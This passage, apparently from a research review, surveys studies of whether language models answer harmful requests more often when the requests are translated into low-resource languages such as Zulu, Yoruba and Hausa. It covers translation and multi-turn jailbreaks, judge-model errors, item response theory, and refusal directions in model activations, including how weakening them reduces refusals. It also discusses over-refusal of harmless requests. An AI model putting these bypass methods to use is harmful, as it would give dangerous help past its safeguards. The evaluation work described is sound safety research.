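| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
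| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that the gaps for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all within one point, but they report a gap of 2.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. The rest of their description fits. Nine of the thirteen models have gaps between −1.5 and +0.7, and the other four account for all of the average difference.

These results support the transfer view more than the coverage view, and they also support the developer view. Capability alone doesn't explain the gaps. Small models like Llama 3.1-8B and EXAONE 3.5-7.8B would be expected to know less Javanese, but Gemma-2-9B is about the same size and has hardly any gap, while Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and a gap of nearly nine points. Whether a company is Chinese also doesn't matter much here, since the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all have gaps at or slightly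 below zero.

One reason to be careful with these results is that they may combine two kinds of request. Lee and colleagues collected 81,900 answers, exactly twice the 40,950 that thirteen models, ten languages and 315 requests would produce, and their appendix does not explain the doubling. They most likely ran both of the original scenarios, plain requests and requests with a jailbreak. That would also explain an unsafe-answer rate above 20%, which is high for plain requests to models of this generation. If they ran both, half of the answers come from the scenario in which Deng and colleagues found that language hardly mattered, and the gap for plain requests alone could be larger than the table suggests.

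Another part of the same paper somewhat supports this suspicion. Lee and colleagues reduced 1,235 scenarios about weapons, terrorism, crime and military secrets to plain requests of one or two sentences, in English and in Korean. On average, five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 4.5 percentage points fewer of these requests in Korean than in English. The five open-weight models from the large international developers answered 6 points more in Korean. They included DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, none of which has a gap in the table above. Korean is a medium-resource language with plenty of text, so a gap there is surprising if these models really treat Swahili like English.

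The significance tests don't help much, so it is safer to go by the sizes of the gaps. Lee and colleagues report p = 0.24 for the overall gap of 2.3 points, which would mean that chance could easily produce it. But the two groups of languages contain more than 57,000 answers in total, and with that many separate answers, such a gap would be very hard to attribute to chance in a standard test. The p-value was probably calculated from a much smaller set of numbers. Lee and colleagues also mark Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 as significant, but not Llama 3.1-8B's gap of 17.4.

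A true gap of zero would mean only that a model is as safe in Swahili as in English, and some models are not very safe in English. Zhang and colleagues found that English is even the weakest language in some companies' models.

### Zulu, Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026), of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, tested Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. These languages have much less text than most of those in MultiJail. Zulu makes up 0.0011% of Common Crawl, about a ninetieth of the low-resource threshold.

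They put the MultiJail requests through Google Translate, translated the results back into English and compared them with the originals on three similarity measures. They kept only the 47 requests that scored well above average on all three. They sent these to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-V3, and labelled the answers by hand.

English was the safest language for every model, but the gaps were mostly small. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. These percentages are consistent with eight and six answers out of 46, so the margin of error is about ten points either way. Across all seven models, the language of a request clearly affected whether the answer was off-target. Its effect on whether the answer was harmful was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), though a test with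 47 requests can miss quite a large gap.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become mostly ineffective as a jailbreak. To show the improvement, they quote a rate of 83.49% for Swahili, which Deng and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 in 2023. That comparison is wrong because the 83.49% can only come from the scenario with an added jailbreak, which Marx and Dunaiski did not use in this test. On plain requests, GPT-3.5 averaged 14.92% across the three low-resource languages, and Bengali alone was at 28.25%, so Swahili was at most 16.5%. The rate for plain requests in Swahili has therefore gone from at most 16.5% in 2023 to 13.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and less than 10% for the other models.

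The Zulu results better support Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the Brown researchers' Zulu requests, which were also plain and translated with Google Translate. In the Stellenbosch test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both gave harmful answers to under 10%. The requests were different, and Marx and Dunaiski had removed those that translated badly, but changing the requests made little difference in the languages that the two 2023 papers share. The prompts alone therefore probably don't fully explain the drop.

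Results differ for long conversations. Marx and Dunaiski used 55 conversations from a collection in which human testers had got models to give harmful answers over several turns. Replaying the messages in English produced harmful answers in 52.7% of cases with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 83.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Replaying machine translations did so less often, especially in Xhosa and Zulu, where many replies were gibberish. Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the first message and continue the conversation themselves with three of the models.

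| Language | Machine translation | Human speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 |
| English (no translation) | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 |
| Zulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 |
| Xhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 |
| Swahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 |

(A gain of 312.65% for Zulu in the text of the paper is evidently a misprint.)

The English results don't fit Marx and Dunaiski's reading of this as proof that poor translation limits how often jailbreaks succeed. Human testers did 15 points better than the script in English, where no translation was needed. Unlike a replayed conversation, they could respond to what the model said, and that advantage applies in every language. Only Afrikaans shows a larger gain than English. Swahili gained almost nothing, but it had a single tester. The Zulu testers' individual rates ranged from 29% to 79%, and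 the person who steered a conversation also decided whether it had ended in harm.

The table shows that low-resource languages gave no advantage to someone using a long conversation to get past refusals. The models were easiest to break in English and Afrikaans, presumably because they understood what the testers wanted.

### Seventy-eight languages and a conditional measure

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, ran a much larger test with much less reassuring results, covering ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The mean "bypass rate" ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

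A bypass rate counts unsafe answers only among prompts that got a safe answer in English, to isolate the harm that translation adds. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts in English and gets 90 safe answers. The tester then translates the prompts into Lao, and 22 of those 90 get unsafe answers, so the bypass rate is 22 out of 90, or 24%. If seven of the ten prompts that failed in English also fail in Lao, the same test gives an ordinary unsafe-answer rate, which covers all 100 prompts, of 29% in Lao and 10% in English, a language gap of 19 points.

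The bypass rate can be well above zero even when a model is equally safe in every language. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to one prompt in five, at random, whatever the language. In English it gives 80 safe answers out of 100, and when the tester translates those 80 prompts, 16 get unsafe answers, which is a bypass rate of 20%. The calculation includes prompts that go from safe to unsafe but leaves out those that go from unsafe to safe. Real models are not this random, but they do change their answers when someone rewords a borderline prompt, and translation always rewords it. So a bypass rate of 22% does not by itself show that the language made a difference.

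Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026), a company that sells multilingual data and testing. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what is evidently the same study, with ten models, 78 low-resource languages and more than 210,000 answers, or roughly 266 prompts per language. It reports how much the ordinary unsafe-answer rate rose from English to the low-resource languages, which is easier to compare with other tests. The rate rose by 20 to 25 points for the most vulnerable group of models, and by about 15 or by 6 to 9 for others. It rose by less than 6 points for the last group because those models were already about as unsafe in English.

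So most of these models had a real gap, and for some it was larger than any in the repetition of MultiJail. Welo Data also found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages, two large African families, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate of unsafe answers were 20% in the Indo-European languages, it would be 29% to 32% in the African ones. Word order made no meaningful difference.

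The company presents translation as a ready-made way around any model's safeguards. Migone's paper is more cautious. It finds that risk is concentrated in some language families, in much the same order for every model, but the machine translations were also worst in those languages, so the ranking of languages may partly reflect translation quality. The finding that holds under all of Migone's controls is that models differ in how much particular language families affect them. Migone also calculated the bypass rate from the same answers in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed places in the ranking. Such a ranking is therefore probably not a reliable way to choose the safest model for a low-resource language.

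### Why the results differ

The choice of languages is probably the largest single reason the two results differ, and both can be right. Lee and colleagues report that the gap has nearly closed for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and Bengali no longer counts as low-resource. Migone's test covers 78 languages, many with far less text than these. In 2023, a single model already showed a more than threefold difference between languages with more text and those with less.

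The prompts also differ. AdvBench and MultiJail mostly contain requests that any developer would want its model to refuse. Welo Data mixed harmful prompts with "controversial" and safe ones, drawn from five collections, including PHTest, which was designed to detect over-refusal. Its fourteen categories of harm include misinformation and medical advice. A model that makes a mistake on a medical question in a language it handles poorly may well give an unsafe answer, even though the question didn't call for a refusal. Such mistakes would raise the rates of unsafe answers in the languages that models handle worst, but they are a different problem from the one Deng and colleagues identified.

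Publication dates are a poor guide to the age of the models tested. Marx and Dunaiski published in May 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Migone's paper appeared in October 2026, but Welo Data had described its results in December 2025, so the paper evidently covers models that were available by that December. Lee and colleagues tested some of the newest models of late 2025 alongside small, considerably older ones, and two of the three largest gaps were in the older models.

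The test by Neuwinger and colleagues is useful because it changes only the model and keeps the languages and prompts fixed. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsafe answers in Amharic, Basque, Bengali or Albanian. Llama-70B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of requests in Chinese, 9.4% in Amharic and 9.8% in Bengali, a smaller version of the 2023 pattern. Olmo-32B's rates were 1.1% in Chinese, 2.8% in Amharic, 24.4% in Albanian and 26.8% in Belarusian. The amount of text in each language can't explain why Olmo's rate in Amharic was so close to its rate in Chinese and so far below its rate in Albanian. Perhaps Olmo's comprehension of Amharic is too poor for it to give unsafe answers more often.

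GPT-OSS-20B has near-zero rates of harmful responses in almost every language, but Neuwinger and colleagues found that it also refuses a large share of harmless requests in every language. They call this "broad refusal" rather than well-judged safety.

There is much less room for dispute about high-resource languages, at least with the better models. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) mixed English with Spanish or Chinese in nine arrangements of the same prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the time in all of them. A Mistral model varied more, which is consistent with the gap Lee and colleagues found in Mistral Large 3.

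The gap for plain requests has therefore shrunk a great deal since 2023 in leading closed models and in some open-weight ones, and the Zulu results suggest that the improvement extends beyond the largest low-resource languages. The gap has not shrunk everywhere, and *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, also reports that models comply in low-resource languages with prompts they reliably refuse in English. The evidence is poor for languages with the least text, because both the translations and the models' understanding get worse, but most of it suggests that a gap remains.

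### Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo

Some of the best evidence on low-resource languages comes from small studies by people who know the languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101, an open-weight model whose training data included Yoruba, refused a good share of the English prompts but none of the Yoruba ones. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English.

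Even with a refusal rate of zero, the models often produced little harm in Yoruba because they hadn't understood the question. The study recommends that testers always report how often a model understood the prompts alongside how often it refused or did harm. A model that cannot understand a request has not handled it safely, and it may become dangerous once its Yoruba improves. But Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts in all three languages and rarely gave a harmful answer in any of them, so better understanding need not make a model dangerous. The transfer view predicts this result, though a result from one model by one company fits the developer view equally well.

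Said and Sani (2025) tested the leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) in Hausa and English. They wrote prompts about West African threats, such as the online fraud known locally as "Yahoo-Yahoo" and home-built "Dane guns", and varied the time frame of the requests. They ran 1,440 tests, about 60 for each combination of model, language and time frame. They had expected safety training not to carry over reliably from English, but they did not find a simple decline from English to Hausa, and they present their results as a challenge to the usual account of a multilingual safety gap.

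Akinode and colleagues found that neither unsafe answers nor off-target answers alone followed the amount of text in a language, but the total of the two rose as the amount of text fell. Igbo, for example, had far more off-target answers than Chichewa, although both are in the lowest resource class of their benchmark. The models' refusals were strongest in Swahili, which is the only African language in MultiJail, so a model that refuses MultiJail's harmful requests in Swahili may still fail in Igbo.

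## What the measured gaps measure

To measure an unsafe-answer rate in Hausa or Bengali, somebody translates English requests, a model answers them, a judge model labels the answers, and researchers average the labels. A mistake at any step can change the rate even if the model's behavior doesn't change. If mistakes are as common in English as in Hausa, they mostly cancel out when researchers subtract one rate from the other. If they are more common in one language, usually the one other than English, they distort the gap.

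### Requests that change in translation

MultiJail is one of the better-translated tests because native speakers did the work. But Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate its Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, and they found 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a request for help with stealing a car had become a question about warming one up, and a request about selling illegal drugs had become one about medicine. Answering these questions is harmless, but the judge model labelled only 43% of the answers to the car question safe, so the mistranslation probably made the models look less safe in Bengali than they are.

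Some of the requests were not clearly harmful in English either. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing this question counts as a safe answer, although it is an over-refusal.

Many testers now translate with a language model that has had its own safety training. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, warn that such a model may refuse to translate a harmful request or may soften it. If testers drop the failures without reporting it, the translated test lacks the requests the translator was most likely to refuse or soften, and the tested model looks safer than it would on the full set. Al Sahili and colleagues translated seven English benchmarks into eleven languages. In the two benchmarks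 that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first, and repeated attempts reduced the failures to four. A later check found that 1.2% of the translations it covered were still in English, so a tester using those would have measured the English rate again. Akinode and colleagues also ran into refusals, which is partly why they used a small open-weight model to translate into Yoruba.

Dropped and softened requests make a model look safer in the tested language, while requests that lose their meaning in translation can make it look safer or less safe. There is therefore no simple correction, but testers can at least report how many translations failed and have a native speaker read the rest.

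### Off-target answers in African languages

An unsafe-answer rate counts an incoherent reply the same as a refusal, because neither gives harmful content. A model that understands a language badly can therefore look safe in it. To find out how much this matters, Akinode and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each answer to their *TukaBench* requests as unsafe, refused or off-target. The benchmark has 100 harmful English requests, which native speakers translated into seven African languages by correcting machine translations. It also has a version of these requests adapted to African settings and 343 new requests by writers in Nigeria. The table gives rounded percentages for requests without a jailbreak, in English and averaged over six of the African languages.

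| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 38 | 56 | 18 | 4 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 9 | 91 | 83 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 33 | 81 | 43 | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 8 | 81 | 80 | 8 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 2 | 76 | 54 | 22 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 23 | 9 | 72 | 79 | 5 | 12 |
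| Average of 16 models | 16 | 17 | 78 | 63 | 6 | 20 |

For the same set of answers, the language gap is one point if the researchers count unsafe answers and fifteen points if they count refusals. By the count of unsafe answers, GPT-3.5 looks slightly safer in the African languages, although it refused a third as often there as in English. Unsafe answers are the better measure of how much harmful text Hausa speakers get today, while refusals are a better guide to whether safety training has carried over from English, and so to what may happen when the model's Hausa improves. Leaving out the off-target answers is a compromise, and gives an average unsafe share of about 17% in English and 21% in the African languages. This assumes the model would have treated the requests it misunderstood like the ones it understood.

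Akinode and colleagues also sent harmless requests, and the results show that poor comprehension causes a good part of the trouble. Averaged over eight models, 13% of answers to these requests were off-target in English, 18% in Swahili and 38% in Yoruba. But comprehension can't explain everything, because Gemini 3.1 Pro understands English well and still gave off-target answers to 22% of the harmful English requests. The off-target label evidently also covers replies that dodge a question without refusing it, which many people would call a reasonable way to handle a harmful request.

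Languages with more resources are affected too. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a study of models that open web pages for the user, audited the harmless answers that four small models gave when they had to write in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were real refusals, and about half were failures to understand or to answer. The scoring rules of *AfriGuard* (2026) do not count a reply as evidence of safe behaviour if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or incomplete.

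### Judge models outside English

To check GPT-4.1's labels, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label 1,500 answers from five models. GPT-4.1 matched the majority label 65% of the time, ranging from 80% in Swahili to 57% in Amharic. Newer judges did little better, with Gemini 3.5 matching it 70% of the time and Claude Opus 5 68%.

The native speakers found a third of the answers unsafe. GPT-4.1 had put the average for the same five models at about 18%, but over a larger set of requests, so the comparison is rough. If GPT-4.1 does miss unsafe answers on this scale, the table's unsafe rates for African languages are too low. But the native speakers labelled no English answers, and GPT-4.1 may miss just as many unsafe answers in English. The size of the true gap on this benchmark will stay uncertain until people label answers in both English and the African languages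 by hand.

Most researchers who use judge models in several languages check them, but often not in the languages where a check is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 such papers on all kinds of tasks. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language. Sometimes that was only English, where a check is least needed. Eight papers report no check, including three of the only four that concern safety or toxic language.

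A judge model can also rate the same material differently in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures consistency across languages on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o had the best result, 0.54, on yes-or-no verdicts about one dataset. The tasks included summaries and question answering, so the figure may not hold for refusals, which are often easier to recognise.

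The judge in *IndicSafeEval* (2026) did better, agreeing closely with native speakers on whether an answer was safe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. But it had only two labels, while GPT-4.1 also had to recognise off-target answers in *TukaBench*, and models probably handle these three languages better than Amharic or Igbo. Agreement can also change within one project. In the Korean study by Lee and colleagues, the panel of judges reached an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 against human labels in one version and 0.75 in another.

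Part of the disagreement comes from the judges' safety standards, not from language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku labelled most English answers about regulated fields unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while other judges were more lenient. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the unsafe-answer rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok model and from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Using the same judge for both languages cancels out some of this effect, but a three-point gap between two studies with different judges may come from the judges.

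### The joint test by government institutes

The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science avoided part of this problem by letting human labels overrule the judge's. Public bodies from eight countries and the European Union took part, led by Singapore's AI safety institute. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages and sent them, with the English originals, to two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. An acceptable answer had to be both safe and relevant, so a model could not pass by writing nonsense.

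On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not identify which model had which score. Most languages, including Chinese and Japanese, did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. English did worse on privacy, where its share of acceptable answers was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Many of the English answers opened with a warning but still provided the requested help.

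Answers of this kind also caused most of the disagreements between people and the judge, a third model. The judge often accepted an answer because of the warning, whereas the human annotators read on to the harmful part. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and on 5% or less in English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese. The judge did worst in Japanese, a language with plenty of text, and did well in Swahili. In Japanese and Telugu, its disagreement with people was as large as the gap the test was meant to measure, so a version of the test without human labels could have given quite different results.

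Human labels can also mislead, because each institute labelled one to three languages, usually with few annotators, so a strict team could make a language look unsafe. The institutes found that in over 80% of the cases where the English and non-English verdicts differed, the model had in fact given different answers. The Canadian team, which labelled the Cantonese answers, found some prompts harmless under Canadian law, including one about copying the poetry of T. S. Eliot, which was out of copyright there. The gap of 10 to 15% is still the best-supported estimate for these two models, but it comes from a single run in each language, after some repeated trials in English and Japanese.

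### Single runs and averages

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one run and answered on the next. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 18 to 28% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance when only the random seed and the randomness setting changed. To see how many runs they needed, they simulated models that differed in a single underlying trait. That trait accounted for 24% of the variation in the answers with one run per prompt and 73% with ten.

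A model's overall rate is much steadier than its answer to any one request. No model's rate moved by more than 2.5 points across the randomness settings. A single run can therefore show that a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests instead of 5%, but not that a particular request works in Thai and fails in English. The models' answers also varied more in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali than in English, so single runs are less reliable in those languages, which are the ones testers most want to learn about. Rankings can change even without new answers, as when nine of Migone's ten models changed places after a recalculation.

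Averages over languages cause a different problem, because they can hide a low score in one language. Yong and colleagues took harmlessness scores, out of 100, for four models from 2022 and 2023 in ten languages and added each model's lowest score. Llama-2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so the last column of the table gives each model's lowest score over the eight languages in which all four models have one.

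| Model | Average | Lowest score | Lowest over eight shared languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 79.0 (Japanese) |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 36.8 (Hindi) |

For someone choosing a model, the comparison between ChatGPT and PaLM-2 matters more than Vicuna's hidden failure in Bengali, because ChatGPT has the highest average score while PaLM-2 ranks first when models are compared by their lowest score in any language. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers. The last column shows a problem with this recommendation. Llama-2's lowest score is higher than ChatGPT's only because Llama-2 has no Bengali score, and ChatGPT scores far higher on the languages both were tested in. A developer could therefore raise its model's reported lowest score by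 testing fewer languages.

The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low, because a language can rank last partly by chance. That language will often have the poorest translations and labels too. An unexpectedly low score is a good reason to retest the language with native speakers, though Vicuna's 18.4 is too far below the rest to be due to chance.

### A formula for separating the causes

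Instead of checking these causes one at a time, Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate several of them together. They borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to tell how able a student is from how hard the questions were. In their version the students are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

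The function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Separate value for each |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in English | Model |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
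| γ | How much harder this language makes requests in general | Language |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language, beyond what γ accounts for | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. An invented request with α = 1 and β = −2 is fairly easy to handle. For a model with θ = 0.9, the number in the brackets is 0.9 − (−2) = 2.9, and σ(2.9) is about 0.95, so the model gives a safe answer about 95% of the time.

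Now suppose the request is translated, and that in the new language the model is a little less safe (δ = −0.2), all requests are a little harder (γ = 0.3), and this request is much harder (τ = 1.2). The number in the brackets is then (0.9 − 0.2) − (−2 + 0.3 + 1.2) = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77. An ordinary test would show a drop of 18 points but not its causes. With τ at zero, the probability would have been 0.92. So about 15 of the 18 points come from something peculiar to this request in this language, perhaps a bad translation, and only 3 come from the model and the language in general.

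Researchers infer these numbers from patterns across many answers. If every model does worse on every request in Javanese, the formula assigns the drop to γ. If only one company's models do worse, it assigns the drop to δ, and if all models do worse on just one Javanese request, it assigns the drop to τ. This works only if some requests are equally hard in every language and can set the scale. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to pick 40 such "anchor" requests and held their τ close to zero.

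That choice is the weakest part of the method. In simulations where half the requests were harder in other languages and none were easier, 60% of the anchors the procedure chose were bad, which is worse than picking at random. In simulations closer to the real data, the share was at most 27%. The formula did pass a stricter practical test. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it without any of the answers in one language, they could still use it to predict which answers in that language would be safe, with a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averages by language scored no better than chance. Knowing how safe a model is in other languages and how hard a request is therefore helps a great deal in predicting which answers will be safe in an untested language, which supports the transfer view.

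The data came from the 61 configurations of 16 models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, with most models run at several randomness settings. Each configuration answered the MultiJail requests ten times, for a total of 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 labelled the answers, and the researchers treated the 0.7% that were incoherent or missing as missing data, not as safe.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ (the correlation was about −0.10), though the few very bad translations had some of the largest values. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American social security number.

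The 1% applies only to τ. If all the Javanese translations were somewhat clumsy, every Javanese request would become harder by a similar amount, and the formula would count that effect in γ. The result rules out poor translation as the main reason some requests behave oddly in a language, but it does not show that translation has little effect on the gap between languages. Better evidence on that is the 2023 comparison in which machine translation raised GPT-3.5's rate by only one point over human translation, though it covered nine languages with fairly good translation programs.

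### Models that are less safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found 22 configurations least safe in English: all 16 of Grok's, all 4 of DeepSeek's and 2 of Anthropic's 5. This count makes the pattern look broader than it is, because many configurations are the same model at different settings. Counting one setting per model leaves 6 of 16 models.

Only the Grok gap is plainly large. Across all Grok configurations, 22.0% of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of the Bengali answers. In the versions without a reasoning stage, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3% at every setting, which leaves little room for a difference between languages.

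Grok might have understood less in Bengali. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a model look for answers that showed a failure to understand the language. It found them in about 4% of the Javanese answers, 2% of the Swahili ones and under 1% of the Bengali ones. Leaving these out changed every rate by less than one point, and English stayed at least six points above the others. The check was lenient because it accepted any refusal as a sign of understanding, and a model may well refuse a request it has only half understood. But when the researchers read 300 pairs of answers themselves, they found the pattern the labels had suggested, with detailed help in English and a short refusal in the other language.

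A second benchmark, XSafety, partly confirms the pattern. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight OpenAI configurations had joined it. Grok's versions without reasoning have a gap too big for judge error or chance to explain. For most other models, whether English is the least safe language seems to depend on the requests used, which is also a reason to doubt the developer view.

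### The gaps that remain

The *TukaBench* averages of 16% unsafe answers in English and 17% in African languages combine three sets of requests with quite different results. The table gives averages over nine models, calculated from the rates that Akinode and colleagues report for each language.

| Requests | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from an English benchmark | 6% | 15% |
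| The same, adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% |
| Written in Nigeria | 22% | 20% |

The last set has no gap, probably because Akinode and colleagues removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused in English. The remaining requests were unusually likely to avoid refusal in English, and some would be expected to lose that advantage in translation. The first set was not filtered this way, so its gap of about nine points is the fairest comparison of the three.

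That gap holds up against each of the errors above. Native speakers corrected the translations, off-target answers can only have hidden unsafe ones, and the human labels suggest that the judge undercounted harm in the African languages. It is also an average, and the models behind it differ enormously. These are the numbers of unsafe answers to the 100 translated requests in English and three of the languages:

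| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 34 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

With 100 requests, a difference of five or six answers could be chance, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each have at most a small gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 2 unsafe answers in English to 58 in Yoruba, a difference too large for mislabelling to plausibly explain away. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, so the developer alone can't explain the gap.

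Poor command of the language does not explain all of these answers. *TukaBench* counts an answer as unsafe only if it substantially gives what the request asked for. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a Mistral model that complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so the model had evidently understood the request.

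## Whether refusal works the same way inside the model in every language

The Mistral model's Swahili answer does not show whether the model had registered the request as harmful. To find out, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the model while it reads the prompt. If a model refuses through the same mechanism in every language, most of what researchers learn about refusal in English should also hold in Swahili. If the mechanism works only in some languages, they have to check each language separately.

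### Directions and scores

A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a few dozen layers, each of which changes them. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. In the models discussed here, each list has several thousand numbers, so one can picture a prompt as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

To estimate a refusal direction, researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts and record the activations at the end of each prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. They average the two groups separately and subtract one average from the other:

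r = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts)

They do this at every layer and keep the direction with the most influence on refusal. Strengthening a model's activations along this direction makes it refuse more, and weakening them makes it refuse less, so the direction helps cause refusals.

Any prompt then has a score that measures how far it lies along the direction. If h is the prompt's activation and |r| is the length of r, the score is

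s = (h · r) / |r|

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

Suppose a model represents each prompt with only two numbers. Harmful English prompts average (4, 3) and harmless ones average (1, −1). The difference between these averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so a prompt's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The model refuses whenever the score is above 3.

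| Prompt | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (4, 3) | 4.8 | Refusal |
| Harmless, English | (1, −1) | −0.2 | Answer |
| Harmful, Yoruba | (2, 1) | 2.0 | Answer |
| Harmless, Yoruba | (0, −1) | −0.8 | Answer |

The harmful Yoruba prompt scores well above the harmless one, so the model has the information that it is harmful. But the score doesn't reach 3, so the model answers. If the model refused everything above 1, it would handle all four prompts correctly. If the harmful Yoruba prompt had also been at (0, −1), the model would have failed to recognise the harm at all, and no cut-off would help. Real models have no single fixed cut-off, but the example shows two different faults that someone who sees only the answers couldn't tell apart.

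### Fourteen languages and one exception

Wang and colleagues translated English prompts into thirteen other languages with Google Translate. For each language, they estimated directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and kept 572 other harmful prompts for testing. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that three small models did not refuse, for six of the languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
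|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
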